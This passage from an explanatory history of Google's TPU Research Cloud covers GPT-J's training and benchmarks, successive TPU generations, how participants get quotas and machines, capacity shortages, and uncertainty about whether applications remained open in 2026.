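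EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*, the model's official description, says that Wang trained the model on a v3-256 slice, which has 32 devices. The model processed 402 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 383,500 steps, slightly more than a million tokens per step. The text came from the Pile, an 825 GB collection that EleutherAI had assembled. Komatsuzaki put the training time at roughly five weeks, and InfoQ (2021) repeated the figure. It is consistent with the speed Komatsuzaki measured, 151,000 tokens per second, at which training would take 31 days without interruptions. At $8 per device per hour, the price Karpathy used in his GPT-2 estimate, five weeks would have cost about $215,000.

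The slice had a theoretical peak of 13.4 petaflops. GPT-J used about 40% of this by the simplest measure, or 60% if one also counts the attention calculations and the results the chips recomputed to save memory. The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo had processed tokens at nearly the same speed on the same hardware. Since each token takes more than twice as much computation in GPT-J, the new program got about 2.25 times as much useful work out of the chips. This gain came partly from JAX and partly from changes Wang and Komatsuzaki had made to the model's design so that the chips communicated less and worked more efficiently.

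The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four standard tests. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, Winogrande whether it can tell what a pronoun refers to, HellaSwag whether it can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, and PIQA whether it has common sense about physical objects.

| Model | LAMBADA | Winogrande | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
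| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 62.2 | 56.5 | 55.8 | 73.0 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 69.7 | 65.3 | 66.1 | 76.5 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 70.3 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 78.0 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 76.2 | 70.2 | 78.9 | 81.0 |

GPT-J roughly matched the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size but scored well below the largest version, which took about 20 times as much computation to train. Small differences in the table may not mean much, because the GPT-3 scores are OpenAI's own, the two groups may have run the tests differently, and any of the models' training data may have included some of the test questions.

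EleutherAI wrote that its GPT-J project "would not have been possible" without computing from TRC, and it thanked the Cloud TPU team for early access to TPU VMs. Other participants then used TRC's machines to adapt GPT-J, according to Google's *Researcher Spotlight*. Martin Müller and Florian Laurent trained a French version called Cedille. Arya Manjaramkar, a tenth-grade student in Canada, worked with a small team to turn GPT-J into a tool for writing Python code.

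Jack Clark, one of the OpenAI employees who had spoken to Leahy in 2019, wrote in *Import AI 253* that it was "quite mysterious" that Google was supplying computing for copies of GPT-3 without really acknowledging it (Clark, 2021). It was unclear whether Google wanted such models to spread across the open internet. EleutherAI, by contrast, had published its reasons, chiefly that safety researchers needed access to large models that companies kept to themselves.

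Google was open about its connection with Wang. Spiridonov's post quoted Wang and mentioned the open-source code Wang had published for training large language models on TPU VMs. TRC's terms required participants to share their research, which explains part of what puzzled Clark. But participants still decided for themselves whether to release a trained model, as they had with GPT-2, and Google offered no guidance on language models on the program's page beyond the general reference to its AI Principles.

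## Newer TPU generations and access since 2022

GPT-J was trained on v3 chips, which Google had introduced in 2018. Google announced their successor, v4, shortly before GPT-J's release, but for about a year the only outside users were selected research teams, including some at Cohere, LG, Meta and Salesforce. On 11 May 2022, *Google Cloud unveils world’s largest publicly available ML hub* (Gupta and Sapozhnikov, 2022) announced that v4 was available in preview to cloud customers generally.

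A v4 chip has a peak speed of 275 teraflops, and a pod has 4,096 chips. Google ran eight of these pods in Oklahoma, according to insideHPC's *Google Cloud Says TPU-Powered Machine Learning Hub Delivers 9 Exaflops Aggregate Power* (2022). Their combined peak speed of nine exaflops was 50 times that of the 1,000 devices Google had promised researchers in 2017.

The new design also helped people who could only get a small part of a pod. A program could use 32 GB of a v4 chip's memory as a single block, twice as much as on v3, so researchers could train somewhat larger models before having to split them up. Slices of 64 or more chips also had wraparound links, which connect chips at opposite edges of the network and shorten the route data takes. In earlier generations, only a full pod had these links.

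In a statement included in the announcement, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, wrote that TRC had given free TPU access to "thousands of ML enthusiasts", who had published "hundreds of papers and open-source github libraries". In October 2019 Stone had counted 1,250 researchers and just over 30 papers. The program had clearly grown, but it's hard to tell by how much because Dean's second figure includes code as well as papers.

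Dean's examples were a project on Persian poetry and one on distinguishing sleepiness from tiredness after exercise. Yang Song's work at Stanford has been far more influential. Song helped develop score-based generative models, which learn to change noisy data slightly so it looks more like real data. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and repeats this step many times. In a testimonial on Google's *Researcher Spotlight* page, Song called TRC's support "absolutely critical" to developing these models and wrote that the idea plays an important role in OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2.

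### Which chips participants have received

Dean called the v4 launch "a major milestone" for TRC but did not say when participants would get the chips. Two undated versions of Google's TRC page show how the offer changed. In the earlier one, Google offered participants "v2 and v3 devices". In the later one, it offered simply "Cloud TPUs" and listed the speed of v4 alongside those of v2 and v3. By then some participants had v4 hardware. Coma, in *Supercharge your AI Research with Google TPUs in VS Code*, describes using a v4-8, which has four chips, for an undergraduate thesis.

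At some point v4 became hard to find outside the program. When the user wok1909 asked on Google's cloud forum why no region seemed to offer it, one reply claimed that Google had dedicated its v4 zone to TRC and that participants could use up to 50 chips for a month. The reply cited only TRC's page, which gives no such limit. Another reply advised asking Google Cloud to enable v4 for the project.

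The evidence that TRC has offered the next two generations, v5e and v6e, comes from participants. In *Student researcher blocked*, a forum post apparently from spring 2026, Rafy reports receiving a quota for both. The other participant, lijiajie-git, wrote *tpu-trc-quickstart*, a set of instructions for an AI coding assistant that reads a participant's approval email and then sets up the machines. According to the instructions, last checked on 11 June 2026, these emails may list v2, v3, v4, v5e or v6e chips.

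In the table below, the years come from *Google TPUs Series*, a personal compilation, and the v5e and v6e speeds come from Google Cloud's documentation.

| Generation | Announced | Earliest known evidence in the program | Peak teraflops per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 2017 | May 2017, the original offer | 45 |
| v3 | 2018 | June 2019, Leahy's GPT-2 project | 123 |
| v4 | 2021 | Undated version of the TRC page | 275 |
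| v5e | 2023 | Spring 2026, Rafy's post | 197 |
| v6e | 2024 | Spring 2026, Rafy's post | 918 |

Participants may have had v5e and v6e well before the first public mention, so the table can't show how long Google waited before adding a generation. Google often quoted v2 and v3 speeds per four-chip device rather than per chip. Its figure for a v3 device works out at 105 teraflops per chip, but Google later used 123. The higher figure fits Gupta and Sapozhnikov's statement that v4 was about 2.2 times as fast as v3.

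No known source shows participants receiving v5p, a 2023 chip that Google designed for training very large models. But v6e has twice v5p's peak speed per chip, and lijiajie-git's instructions cover slices of 64 v6e chips. Such a slice has a peak speed of about 59 petaflops, a third of that of the entire pool Google offered in 2017. Even 64 of the cheaper v5e chips reach 12.6 petaflops, nearly as much as the slice that trained GPT-J. (The last number in a name such as v6e-64 still counts cores, but these chips have only one core each, so it now counts chips as well.)

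In August 2026 Google still advertised a pool of "more than 1,000 Cloud TPU devices", the same number as in 2019, and "thousands" of chips. It had removed the list of generations and their speeds, and said only that each chip could provide "teraflops of ML acceleration". It is therefore hard to tell from the device count how much computing power the program now has.

### Recent research

InstaDeep, a UK-based AI company, joined TRC in 2022. Alexandre Laterre, who leads its research and development team, wrote in a testimonial for Google that the program quickly became the "primary infrastructure for all our research". The team used it to develop models of plant and human DNA, and published the human DNA models in *Nature Methods*. It also built ProtBFN and AbBFN, which generate the amino acid sequences of proteins and antibodies and could help researchers design new medicines.

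InstaDeep also used TRC for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Early Cloud TPUs had been poorly suited to this. Its open-source tool Jumanji is a collection of practice environments written in JAX, so the simulated task can run on the same chip as the network learning to solve it. This avoids constantly transferring data from a separate processor. InstaDeep also released tools for storing past experience and for training several agents together.

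Laterre did not say how many chips InstaDeep used or which generations they were. InstaDeep could hardly have relied on TRC for all its research with a single 30-day grant, so Google must have extended its access repeatedly or made a longer arrangement. InstaDeep's case also shows that the program was still open to businesses that published their work, as Stone had promised in 2017.

Individual programmers also benefited. Ross Wightman maintains timm, a widely used PyTorch library of image models with almost 800 sets of trained weights. Wightman used TRC to improve the training methods and to rebuild two of Google's image models, MaxViT and CoAtNet, in PyTorch. Rafy's 2026 project was in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Rafy wanted to analyze the internal signals of Google's Gemma 2 language model but had trouble getting started.

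### Quotas and costs

According to a July 2026 copy of Google's FAQ, anyone could sign up, and Google invited approved applicants on a rolling basis. Once someone accepts, Google adds a temporary TPU quota to their Google Cloud project. Coma told readers to expect the quota three or four days after sending in the project's details. Coma and lijiajie-git both say the usual term is 30 days, and Coma adds that participants can ask for another 30. Presser reported the same initial term in 2021. This term is much shorter than the "several months" Stone offered the conference audience in 2019.

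A quota is only an upper limit. Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU quotas* defines it as the number of cores a project may use, with separate limits for each generation and for on-demand and preemptible machines. The default limit for preemptible v6e is 1,536 cores per project in a zone (a Google data center location). Google obviously doesn't keep that many chips idle for every customer. According to lijiajie-git, a TRC quota is valid only in the zone named in the approval email, and requests in other zones always fail.

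Participants request machines through a queue. A request may wait minutes or hours until enough chips are free, and then Google has to prepare the machines, which has taken more than two hours, according to lijiajie-git. A 64-chip slice needs 16 host computers, but a new project can normally have only eight public internet addresses in a region, so the request will fail unless the participant first sets up a private network.

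In lijiajie-git's experience, preemptible machines last only a few hours on average before Google takes them back. Google may give about 30 seconds' warning, which is too little to reliably save a large model. The instructions therefore recommend saving to Google's cloud storage after each stage of training.

Participants still have to pay for storage and other services, though Google's FAQ calls these costs "generally minimal". Even these costs were a serious obstacle for Rafy, an undergraduate in Bangladesh with no budget and no international credit card. Google would not let Rafy start a machine without verified billing details, so the free quota went unused. Rafy had applied for separate research credits on 8 April but expected to wait four to six weeks, about as long as a standard TRC grant lasts. Requiring a credit card works against Stone's goal of spreading opportunity around the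 world, even if Google charges little.

### When no machines are free

Several participants have reported having a quota but being unable to get TPUs. gzhu06, in *Availability of TPUv3 for TRC participants*, had used the program without trouble for months, then spent days requesting a v3-256 slice, the size used to train GPT-J, and being told there was "no capacity". Avyukth, in *Cloud TPU allocation time*, had waited 12 hours for a v4-32 slice, which has only 16 chips. The reply on Google's forum suggested buying a reservation to make access more reliable, although the program is meant to be free.

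In *Cannot use listed and ready TPU from VM for pretraining*, a user who had joined TRC three times in two years recalled easily getting five regular v3-8 devices in the past, but this time struggled to get even one preemptible device. Paying customers may have had trouble too. In *TPUv3 capacity in europe-west4*, another user, not identified as a TRC participant, reported that a 16-chip v3 slice had been unavailable for about a week, although smaller ones were easy to get.

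These posts are undated, and people rarely write to a forum when everything works, so the posts can't show how common shortages were or whether they got worse. But demand for TPUs in general was very high by 2026. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*, based on a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes Google's own researchers competing for chips because the company had promised so many to Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's deal alone covered up to a million Ironwood chips, Google's seventh generation. The article does not discuss TRC. TRC participants mostly use older chips, so the effect on them may have been small, but a free program is an obvious place for Google to look for spare capacity.

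### Google's newest chips and software

By late 2026 Google was two generations past v6e. In April 2026 it followed Ironwood with two eighth-generation chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for running trained models. On 9 November, Vahdat (2026) announced two more systems in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. Williams (2026) explained in *Google launches two new TPUs for long-context AI and hardware-level data security* that TPU 8tx adds hardware protection for private data and TPU 8i Max handles very long inputs, such as hours of video.

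No known source shows TRC offering Ironwood or any eighth-generation system. Google gives some academics its latest chips through a separate award. According to *Call for proposals 2026 Google awards for ML research and education*, winners also receive $25,000 to $100,000, mainly to support graduate students or faculty. Applicants must submit a research or teaching proposal, so the award would not have helped someone like Leahy.

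*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) attributes the long success of TPUs partly to their stable basic design, which lets programmers reuse improvements to models and compilers on later generations. This makes using older chips less of a handicap, since a participant who gets a program working well on v4 can probably keep much of that work when moving to a newer chip.

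PyTorch users also gained a new option on 20 October 2026, when Google published the code of TorchTPU. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) describes it as a joint project with Meta to let PyTorch work on TPUs "out-of-the-box". PyTorch/XLA came with a similar promise in 2020, but the results were mixed. *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges some models will still need design changes or specially written code to get the most from the chips. TRC participants can use TorchTPU even if TRC doesn't offer it, since anyone can download the code, but they need a chip that it supports.

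### Are applications still open?

It is unclear whether new researchers could still apply in late 2026. One application form, Google's *Accelerate your research with the TPU Research Cloud*, was open in November 2024 and perhaps as late as September 2025. Applicants entered their name, email address, organization, job and country, but nothing about their proposed research. By 30 May 2026 Google had stopped accepting responses to the form.

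According to the July FAQ, anyone could still sign up on TRC's main page. But by 27 August, the text of that page no longer included "Apply now", and Google had changed "apply for access to" a cluster to "access". A redesign that moved the link or turned it into an image could explain the missing words, but the change to the sentence looks more deliberate. However, Google still promised free TPUs to "researchers accepted into the TRC program" on the same page, which suggests that it had not ended the program.

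Google may have replaced the form, paused applications or started inviting people privately. The closed form may not have been the one behind the "Apply now" link, and there is no known announcement of a closure. The FAQ is weak evidence that applications were open, because Google had also left in its old advice about using a small separate machine to control the TPUs. A pause in public applications seems somewhat more likely than not, but existing participants were apparently still using their quotas that summer.
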